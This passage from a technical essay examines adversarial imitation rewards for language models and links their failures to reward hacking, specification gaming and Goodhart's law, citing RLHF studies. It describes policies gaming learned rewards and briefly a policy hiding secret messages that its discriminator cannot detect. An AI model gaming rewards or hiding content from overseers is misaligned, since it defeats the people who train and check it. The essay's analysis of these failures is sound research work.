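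Choosing features is still less work than writing a reward. The story prompt included an instruction to describe tone, but nobody had to specify that about a tenth of the stories should be ominous, because the demonstrations supplied that proportion. In a similar test, Wiliński and colleagues compared their learned reward with a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings it used as inputs. Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen model, the learned reward gave a win rate of 85.8 per cent, while the plain average gave 73.8, which was lower than fine-tuning alone. Without fine-tuning first, both gave about 72. With a fine-tuned Gemma model, the plain average did better, at 75.9 against 61.8. Learning from demonstrations can thus add a lot to a chosen set of features, but not reliably. The learned reward also had access to length and topics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect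 of the learned weights.

A more serious problem is that the discriminator can't penalise flaws in anything the feature map leaves out. If a summary never mentions dialogue, for example, the discriminator can't detect that the policy has stopped writing any. A verifier that reads the whole output can cover some of these gaps, as the judge does in VARL's story writing. The policy might also learn to exploit the summariser by writing stories that get favourable summaries, whatever their quality.

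Damani and colleagues' evaluation partly tests whether matching the features in the summary prompt also preserves other features. GPT-5.5 labelled the stories on 15 properties, and VARL's stories were closer to the human distribution than those of the policy trained on the judge alone. Some of these properties, such as tone and originality, also appear in the summary prompt, while others, such as verb tense and the amount of dialogue, do not. The published distance averages all 15, so separate figures for the two groups are needed to tell whether the properties outside the prompt were preserved.

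## Would a perfect discriminator remove the problem?

Most of the failures described so far involve a discriminator that is outdated, too narrow or dependent on an easy cue. With a perfect discriminator, theory predicts that the policy would end up writing exactly as the expert does, which would leave nothing to exploit. The argument has five premises:

1. The discriminator is optimal for the current policy at every step of training.
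2. It reads the whole output.
3. The demonstrations are plentiful enough to show how often the expert writes every possible output.
4. The policy is able to match those frequencies.
5. Training finds the policy that matches them.

### Why the conclusion follows

Goodfellow and colleagues substitute the ideal score, ρ/(ρ+π), into the discriminator's objective. The result is

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(ρ, π),

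where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, mix the two distributions half and half, take the KL divergence of each from the mixture, and average the two. A KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions. The JSD is therefore zero only when the expert and the policy both equal their mixture, and so equal each other.

The table returns to the expert who writes type A replies 80 per cent of the time and type B replies 20 per cent:

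| Policy's share of type A | JSD | Ideal score for A | Ideal score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.193 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.051 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.075 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

A policy that overshoots to 100 per cent type A is further from the expert than one that writes equal amounts of both, and a perfect discriminator would now score type B higher. The same holds for any surface feature. If the policy uses more bullet points than the expert, for example, the divergence is above zero and some other output gets a higher reward. The objective is also convex in the policy's probabilities, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and small enough steps downhill lead to the expert.

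The proof doesn't define a score for outputs that neither the expert nor the policy writes. A perfect discriminator could give 0.99 to a page of exclamation marks, because no such page has affected its loss. Once the policy writes one, the ideal score falls to 0, but if the designer has frozen the discriminator, the page will still score 0.99. Even in theory, the protection depends on constantly refitting the discriminator.

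### Finite demonstrations and limited discriminators

The first and third premises are hard to satisfy together. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) compares a bell curve in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. The JSD between the two is log 2, the largest possible value, because a new draw never lands exactly on a sampled point. Long replies are similar, since an expert almost never writes the same thousand words twice. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could store the demonstrations, score them 1 and everything else 0, including new replies by the same expert. Żołna and colleagues' robot discriminators did something similar with 100 arrangements of blocks.

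A policy can earn a reward from a perfect discriminator only by reproducing the demonstrations. Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would make it overfit. In their experiments, they instead alternate one discriminator step with one generator step.

Limiting the discriminator's size prevents this memorisation but creates a different problem. Arora and colleagues define a "neural net distance", which in its simplest form is the largest gap in average score that any discriminator of a given size can produce between two sources. They prove that a moderate number of samples, roughly proportional to the discriminator's number of parameters, is enough to estimate this distance. A policy that only repeats that many of the expert's outputs is therefore almost indistinguishable from the expert to every discriminator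 of that size.

Suppose that the discriminator for one prompt must choose from 100 yes-or-no checks on a reply. Take about 2,000 random replies from the expert. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 99 per cent probability that the share passing each check is within five percentage points of the expert's true share, for all 100 checks at once. A policy that only ever picks at random from those 2,000 replies would therefore look almost the same as the expert to the discriminator. With a million possible checks, about 3,800 replies would be enough. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because the discriminator has too few checks to detect the lack of variety.

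All the replies in this argument are the expert's own, so the theorem shows a loss of variety and does not cover bad answers. But bad answers can also go undetected, because the distance depends only on what discriminators of the given size can compute. If none of them can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, a policy that writes invalid proofs in the expert's style can have a distance of zero.

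Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real image generators lose variety in this way. They used the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of just 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a sample of s images is likely to contain a duplicate, the generator probably produces only about s² distinct images. They used software to find the most similar pairs in a sample, then checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

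A batch of 400 images from a standard face generator contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies that the generator could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. Its training set had more than 200,000. For another generator, trained on small photographs of objects, batches of only 50 cars or frogs contained duplicates that often, which implies about 2,500 distinct images of each. The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory would suggest.

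Arora and Zhang call the test of discriminator size crude, and duplicates can also appear when a generator produces a huge range of images but favours a few. The test should transfer easily to language. Researchers could train policies against discriminators of different sizes, sample several hundred replies to one prompt from each policy, and count near-duplicates. If larger discriminators led to more varied replies, limited discriminator capacity would be part of the reason that adversarially trained policies produce repetitive text.

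The fifth premise, that training finds the match, has weaker support. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, but real training adjusts a network's weights, and progress can then stop at several different points. Arora and colleagues ask whether a stable point even exists, since a game such as rock, paper, scissors has no fixed choice that is safe for both players. They prove that an approximate one exists if the generator's parameter count can be roughly the square of the discriminator's, but note that gradient training may not find it.

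At that stable point the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input, and the result holds whatever the real data look like. When the discriminator is small, a score of 1/2 everywhere is weak evidence of good imitation, because a large enough generator can reach it without matching the data.

### From the right style to the right answer

Suppose the expert always writes in a certain style and always gives the right answer. The policy can write in any style, but only 30 per cent of its answers are right. At first it never uses the expert's style. Style alone then separates the two sources perfectly, so even an ideal discriminator gives every policy output a score of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

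Now suppose the policy uses the expert's style in some of its outputs, equally often for right and wrong answers. The table compares an ideal discriminator with one that can detect only style. The last column is the difference between their average losses, which is how much the style-only discriminator would reduce its loss by learning to check answers.

| Policy outputs in the expert's style | Ideal score, right answer in that style | Ideal score, wrong answer in that style | Style-only score, either answer | Loss saved by checking answers |
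|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | 0 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

At the start of training, learning to check answers would not help the discriminator. The benefit grows as the policy adopts the expert's style, and it is largest when the styles match. An ideal discriminator then scores a right answer 1/1.3, or 0.77, and a wrong one 0, so the reward strongly favors right answers. Learning the style can therefore be a step toward learning the task.

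Learning can also stop once the styles match, which is the empty matching described earlier. The style-only discriminator then gives every output 0.5, and accuracy stays at 30 per cent. This happens if the discriminator can't check answers, if the designer has frozen it, or if it has too few demonstrations to learn what a right answer looks like. At that point, the ideal discriminator's AUC is 0.85 (counting ties as half), while the style-only discriminator's is 0.5, so an AUC near 0.5 with accuracy still at 30 per cent means training has stalled.

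The example also shows why it may be too early to judge a discriminator in the first part of a run, when even an ideal one would rely heavily on style. Testing is more informative after the surface features have converged, when a useful discriminator should begin to respond to edits that change only the answer.

### When the policy cannot match the expert

In that example, an ideal discriminator rewards correct answers even if the policy can't be right every time, but only because the expert is never wrong. In *Against mimicry*, an article on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes what can happen when the expert is sometimes wrong.

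A person stacking blocks succeeds in three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. An ideal discriminator gives the robot's slow successes a score of 0, because the person never stacks slowly, and gives its failures a positive score, because the person sometimes fails too. The robot is therefore hardest to tell from the person when it fails every time. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the person is then 0.59, compared with 0.69 when it always succeeds slowly.

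A better discriminator makes this worse, because a discriminator can penalise slow success only if it detects the difference in speed. Language models could face the same problem. If an expert solves most problems with proofs that the policy can't produce, and occasionally replies "I don't know", an ideal discriminator would favour a policy that always says it doesn't know.

Some of the remedies from earlier sections help here and others don't:

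- Removing the failed attempts from the demonstrations takes away the reward for failing. But slow successes still score 0, so every output the robot can produce earns the same.
- Multiplying the score by a verifier's result, as Damani and colleagues do, also gives 0 to everything. A slow success passes the verifier and gets 0 from the discriminator.
- Adding the two rewards works, because a slow success earns 1 and a failure earns less. In the arithmetic puzzles, where the policy could alter the test, adding them was the worse choice.
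- Hiding the speed from the discriminator works too. It then compares only how often each side succeeds, and the rewards for success and failure are equal when the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

In that post, Christiano suggests falling back on maximising an objective, such as a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces what the person intended. He calls this sensible but wants to avoid some of the problems that maximisation brings.

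In a later proposal, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human and the machine each try to look like the other, but the human must still complete the task. In the block example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot's slow successes would start to earn a reward. For text, a human expert could write correct answers using the policy's punctuation and layout, which would remove those surface cues from the demonstrations. A designer could approximate this by having a language model rewrite existing demonstrations in the policy's style, though the policy would then learn nothing from the expert's style, and the rewriting could introduce errors.

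The proposal works only for tasks that the human and the machine can do in some shared way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they share no way of moving for the machine to learn. The proposal also requires a discriminator whose judgements the human can understand well enough to adapt to them.

How often a policy will fall short in this way is debatable. Notes by Eli, a commenter on a critique of Christiano's proposals, include the argument that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It should be easier to build a program that beats the historical Go master Shuusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shuusaku's. A person is far more capable than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. On this view, the fourth premise fails even for very capable policies, and what matters is which of the expert's properties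 they give up. If the discriminator gives heavy weight to an easily copied habit, they may keep the habit and give up the correct answers.

### Does the discriminator need to be more capable than the policy?

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes two failures of imitation, only the first of which the discriminator detects. In the first, humans always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the policy can't. A discriminator that checks the grids will detect the difference, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzles itself. In the second, the policy produces photographs of cat drawings with secret messages hidden in the image data. The discriminator receives the entire photograph but can't detect the message, so the policy isn't penalized for including it.

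The second premise, that the discriminator reads the whole output, is therefore not enough, because the discriminator must also be able to work out what the output contains. An ideal discriminator with unlimited computation would detect the messages, since they make the policy's photographs statistically different from the human's. The policy needs only one encoding, but a real discriminator may have to search through a huge number of possible encodings to find it.

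A more capable discriminator wouldn't necessarily remove the problem either. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that it can be difficult to oversee an agent by controlling the reward it maximises, even when the overseer is smarter. The reward works if, from the policy's point of view, it is a good enough estimate of what the overseer wants. A capable overseer can fail to provide such a reward if the relevant facts are hard to recover from the finished output. For example, an expert reviewer who reads only a summary of an experiment may be unable to tell whether the policy made up the data.

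Whether the discriminator needs to be more capable therefore depends on the task. A less capable discriminator may be enough when checking is easy, as with Sudoku or the Hamiltonian cycles in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but even a more capable one may fail when flaws are easier to hide than to find. Surface features are usually easy to check and meaning is sometimes harder, so a weak discriminator will tend to enforce the expert's style more reliably than the expert's reasoning.

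Christiano's proposal assumes a discriminator that can learn to tell success from failure at the task, but also notes that adversarial networks work best when neither side gets far ahead of the other. These requirements can conflict, because a discriminator that recognises every error may also recognise every policy output and saturate.

Training on likelihood, as SFT does, has the opposite strengths. Arbital's article on training procedures says that it avoids the problem of hidden messages, because the policy's score is the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Any probability the policy gives to photographs with secret messages leaves less for the human's photographs. But a likelihood score doesn't show clearly when a policy is bad in absolute terms. A policy that can't solve Sudoku gives the human's solution a low probability, but any long and unpredictable answer normally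 gets a low probability too. A discriminator can detect the failure directly by checking the grid.

### What remains after a perfect match

If all five premises held, the policy would write semicolons, bullet points and long replies exactly as often as the expert does, so overshoot would be impossible. The policy would still copy the expert's mistakes and any habits that the designer doesn't want. For example, if the tutor happens never to use semicolons, the policy wouldn't use them either.

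Suppose an expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the policy has improved to 95 per cent. An ideal discriminator scores right answers 0.9/(0.9 + 0.95), or 0.49, and wrong answers 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or 0.67. Wrong answers score higher because the policy gives fewer of them than the expert does, so training pushes the policy's accuracy back down to 90 per cent. A policy that matched the demonstrations perfectly would also reproduce any tampering they contain. A verifier or better demonstrations can correct these faults, but a better discriminator can't.

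A perfect match also leaves the designer without a reward to use elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the ideal discriminator in Ho and Ermon's method outputs 0.5 for every situation and action once training succeeds. A new policy trained on that score would learn nothing. Their method, AIRL, builds the discriminator from two parts:

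D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where π is the current policy's probability of the action and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The formula already contains the policy's probability, so f doesn't have to change to cancel it. When the policy matches the expert, D is 1/2 and exp(f) must equal the expert's probability ρ. The score is flat, but f = log ρ still distinguishes common expert actions from rare ones.

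For robots, that is still a poor reward to reuse, because it favours the expert's particular actions even in surroundings where they no longer work. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s is the current state, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor. The terms in h can absorb the value of being in a good position, which depends on how the robot's world works. What remains in g depends only on the state itself. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

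They tested this by learning a reward in one setting and training a new policy with it in another. In a small maze, they moved a wall to block the expert's route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant crawled forward on its hind legs and scored 130. It scored 316 with a policy trained on the true reward and −59 with one copied over from Ho and Ermon's method.

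Using a state-only reward lowers performance when nothing changes between training and use. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. Ho and Ermon's method scored 1,643.

AIRL would help less with surface features in text. When one action is a whole reply, the function it recovers is the log of the expert's probability of writing that reply, which reflects the expert's punctuation and layout as well as their judgement. In the maze, Fu and colleagues could separate the goal from the route because the goal is a property of the place the agent reaches. A finished reply still contains its semicolons, so a reward that depends only on the finished text can still depend on them.

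Reusing such a reward alone may also fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour. If the expert writes 80 per cent type A replies and 20 per cent type B, log ρ is 1.39 higher for A than for B. AIRL trains the policy on f − log π, whose second term rewards varied outputs, so the best policy also writes 80 per cent type A. A designer who reuses f without the − log π term gets a policy that writes only type A.

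## How this relates to specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Researchers have several names for a policy earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Most come from work on hand-written rewards or rewards learned from human judgements, so they only partly fit a discriminator. The choice of name matters because each one suggests a different fix.

### Specification gaming

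*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The term also covers the gaming of learned rewards. In another example, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the people judging it thought it was grasping the object.

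Specification gaming can include exploiting a learned discriminator, even though nobody writes the discriminator's reward. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, designers specify the task when they choose the demonstrations, the source labels and what the discriminator can read. The resulting objective is to produce outputs that this discriminator can't tell from the demonstrations. A policy that pads its replies to the expert's length can satisfy that objective without doing what the designers intended.

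The term "reward hacking" fits less well when the policy gains nothing. In Żołna and colleagues' experiment with two irrelevant blocks, the policy failed to learn the task but did not find a loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, requires an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. By that definition, saturation is a different kind of training failure.

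### Reward hacking as a disagreement between two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's average true reward and J₂ its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each equally. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. It then gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal is possible among policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms.

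Hacking is much harder to rule out when policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

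Even a slight preference for a surface feature can make a policy less accurate. Suppose a frozen discriminator gives a reply 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for having no semicolons. A policy that is right 80 per cent of the time and always uses semicolons averages 0.80 points, while one that is right 75 per cent of the time and never uses them averages 0.85. Optimisation could therefore move from the first policy to the second, reducing accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent.

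By this standard almost every useful reward is hackable, so the definition can't separate a good discriminator from a bad one. It covers only whether hacking is possible, not how likely or damaging it would be. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and conclude that learned rewards may work better as aids to training than as specifications to optimise.

Refitting the discriminator complicates the comparison because each refit changes the proxy. The theorem covers each version of the discriminator separately. Over a whole run with ideal refits and the log-odds reward, the policy's average reward is −KL(π ‖ ρ), which isn't linear, so the proof doesn't apply. The definition still does, because a policy that is right more often than the expert can earn less reward than one that matches the expert.

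Wiliński and colleagues' frozen run is a clear case of reward hacking in this sense, because the policy's score rose while its win rate fell. Empty matching is a less clear case, because quality may stay level as the reward rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Empty matching resembles the weak form, and overshoot resembles the strong form.

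They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. Large errors are more dangerous when they are more common, because heavy optimisation finds them. This gives some reason to prefer a reward with a ceiling, such as log D, to the log-odds, which can grow without limit. But a ceiling isn't sufficient protection, since Wiliński and colleagues used log D and reward hacking still occurred.

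### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four types.

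**Regressional.** A measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also selects for lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves. A rise in the score then predicts a rise in quality of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

times that amount. The fraction is the square of the correlation between score and quality. Fanconi and colleagues' best discriminator had a correlation of 0.54 with correctness, which would make about 29 per cent of any gain in reward real. This is only a rough guide, because correctness is yes or no and a preference for certain punctuation isn't random noise. A policy can learn to write fewer semicolons, whereas it can't learn to be lucky. Quality also keeps rising with the score under this model, so it can't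 explain a fall.

In **extremal** Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Overshoot against a frozen score is one case. In the earlier example, where the expert's replies averaged 500 words and the policy's 300, the log-odds keep rising with length, but the log of the expert's probability density rises by 2 between 300 and 500 words, then falls by 4.5 between 500 and 800. So a higher score means a more expert-like length up to 500 words and a less expert-like one after that.

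Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A model may be too simple or have too little data to capture the true relationship, or the relationship itself may differ in the new region. The length example has the second cause, since its score is exactly right for the two original distributions. Both causes may have affected Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator, because it fitted a simple curve to lengths and then scored replies far longer than usual.

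In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, a measure can track the goal without producing it. Suppose the expert's replies are longer because they contain more information. Picking the longer of two naturally written replies would then tend to pick the more informative one, but padding a reply adds words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who improves results by changing the grades. Rewarding a correlate of quality is an error of this kind, and it often leads to empty matching.

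The extremal and causal variants are easy to confuse because Gao and colleagues illustrate both with answer length. In the causal case, even the first sentence of padding fails to improve a reply of ordinary length. In the extremal case, longer replies are better within the usual range and stop being better only beyond it. To tell the two apart, a designer can compare padded replies with naturally long ones at the same word count. Fein and colleagues' mathematics answers provide the padded half of that comparison.

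In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. An example is the cobra effect, named after a story in which officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a policy on a discriminator's score resembles offering that bounty. Cai and colleagues use adversarial-sounding terms to describe a policy that cycled through strategies to exploit its critic. A policy that represents nothing about its critic could show the same cycle, because reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring output more common. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

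*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. It also objects, more tentatively, that the adversarial category depends on agents while others are statistical. This makes the adversarial category hard to apply to discriminators, because a reward curve can show that a score has stopped tracking quality, but not whether the policy has a goal that conflicts with the designer's.

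| Failure | Meets the letter but misses the intent? | Reward and quality | Closest Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot against a frozen score | Yes | Reward rises, quality can fall | Extremal |
| Empty matching | Yes, for that discriminator | Reward rises, quality stays level | Causal |
| Saturation | No | Reward hardly changes | None |
| Return of an old trick | Yes, until the next refit | Both can swing | Adversarial, if the policy counts as an agent |

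### Hacking, or a badly chosen objective?

There are two defensible views of empty matching, in which the policy copies the expert's surface but its answers get no better.

On one view, the policy has hacked its reward, even though that reward was learned. The designer wanted the policy to learn the expert's skill and used the discriminator's score to measure it, but the policy got a high score without learning the skill.

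The opposing view is that the policy did what the designer asked, since the discriminator now classifies its outputs as the expert's. On this view, the designer's mistake was to train the discriminator on labels of who produced each output when the aim was quality. Calling this a hack could lead the designer to restrain the policy with a stronger KL penalty without correcting the objective.

The designer can often settle which description is better by keeping the policy fixed and training a more capable discriminator on the same source labels. If the new discriminator can recognise the policy by its wrong answers, the policy matched the demonstrations only in ways the first discriminator could detect. The proxy therefore failed to measure imitation, and "hacking" is a fair description. If no discriminator can find a difference, the policy has imitated the expert as closely as anyone can measure,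 and any remaining fault, such as copying the expert's errors, comes from choosing imitation as the objective. Because the new discriminator might be relying on another surface cue, the designer should also check how it responds to edits that change only the meaning.

Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for rewards learned from preferences, between a reward model that fails to match the labels and labels that fail to match what people intended. Their experiments measure only the first failure.

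### Reward models trained on preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or a judge model compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. This is close to training a discriminator on pairs, except that the label records which reply was preferred instead of which source wrote it. If one policy wrote both replies, its habits appear in both and don't predict the winner unless the judges happen to like or dislike them. Preference labels can also separate a correct reply from a wrong one by the same policy, whereas source labels would put both in the same class.

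Judges favour some kinds of formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of the LMSYS Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Preferred replies averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8 per cent of preferred replies and 31.7 per cent of the others, and exclamation marks in 18.5 per cent and 15.8 per cent. These differences could partly reflect better content, so the researchers also tested each feature separately. They made 200 pairs per feature, each matching a reply that contained the feature with a copy that had only that feature removed, and counted how often a judge or reward model preferred the original. An unbiased judge or model would choose the original about 50 per cent of the time.

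| Judge or reward model | Bold type | Lists | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 77.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 38% |

The exclamation mark results show directly how punctuation affects learned rewards, but they don't cover discriminators trained on source labels. The effect changes direction from one model to another, as expected if the cue depends on the training data. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce bias, but it prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

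A small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs, after removing those with replies that contained bold type or lists. A reward model trained on these pairs preferred bold type 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold type, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, raised this to 88 per cent. For lists, adding 0.14 per cent, or about a hundred pairs, raised the preference from 51 to 71.5 per cent. If so few pairs can have this effect, a discriminator should very easily pick up a habit that marks the expert in nearly every demonstration.

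Policies then amplified the preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared offline training, which ranks one batch of replies, with online methods, which keep ranking fresh replies from the current policy. The online methods increased the use of bold type and lists more than offline training did. The reward model stayed fixed, so the fresh replies only gave the policy more chances to find features that the reward model scored highly.

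Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists was a poor remedy because it removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Giving the model two outputs worked better. Training encouraged one output to track the formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the researchers kept the second. The preference for bold type fell from 89 to 54.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. The same design could remove a known cue from a discriminator, but the remaining signal would still predict the source and might consist of other surface cues.

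More recent reward models still depend on style. RM-Bench tests reward models on easy pairs, in which the better reply has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which the worse reply does. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an ordinary reward model was right on 87.6 per cent of easy pairs and 42.0 per cent of hard ones. A comparison model that corrected only for length was right on 46.3 per cent of easy pairs and 72.0 per cent of hard ones, apparently because it now preferred short replies to long ones. Its average on a broader test fell from 74.0 to 64.6. Fein and colleagues report rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and length, even in models trained to remove length bias, though some of the longer replies may deserve their higher reward.

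Labels that record quality don't guarantee a safe reward either. Tien and colleagues generated preferences from a known true reward for three simulated robot tasks. In a task where the robot had to reach a target, the learned reward was 96.6 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it made the robot fold its arm and spin, and succeeded 10 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time, yet the learned reward scored it below the spinning policy. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in leading reward models, which can score gibberish above good reference answers.

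### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy optimises a fixed reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

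The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5. The gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and is back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failures of the proxy.

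Gao and colleagues say the problem applies to fixed proxies such as discriminators and reward models, but they experimented only with preference models. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen run looks like the falling part of the curve. It began from a fine-tuned policy that was already close to the expert, which may explain why there was so little to gain before the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 fitted Gao and colleagues' formula well. Smaller policies, and those held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

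In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the subject is how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the KL divergence K reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the data supports twice the KL divergence but only about 41 per cent more gain. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The rule assumes that the labels reflect true quality, perhaps with some noise. A million source labels would give a better estimate of how the expert and the policy differ, but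 those labels need not reflect quality.

### What each description recommends

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a mistake in the specification, so the fix is a better specification. For a discriminator, that means changing the labels, restricting its inputs or adding a verifier. Causal Goodhart failures need the same fixes, because padding replies doesn't improve their quality, however early training stops. Removing a single cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in a reward model shifts optimisation onto other biases correlated with it. The paper predicts that correcting for length would shift optimisation towards flattery and expressed confidence, which would be harder to notice than a high word count.

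Optimising less can be enough to prevent extremal failures. The designer can stop early, use a stronger KL penalty or choose among a few finished answers. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The penalty can do more against a frozen discriminator, as the earlier calculation showed. Either way, the designer needs a separate measure of quality to know when to stop.

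An adaptive reward also addresses extremal failures, and adversarial ones if it is still trained on old exploits. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining a reward model in k equal stages adds β d log k to the gold score. In the illustration above, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that the stages' distances add up. Under these assumptions, retraining does not reduce regressional losses, which are part of α.

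That calculation is for RLHF, where each new stage adds new judgements of quality. Krakovna and colleagues also expect further human feedback to correct a reward model that a policy has exploited. Refitting a discriminator adds only new source labels. The discriminator can use these to detect that the policy's replies have become too long, but once the lengths match, the labels may contain no easily learned evidence that the answers are still wrong.
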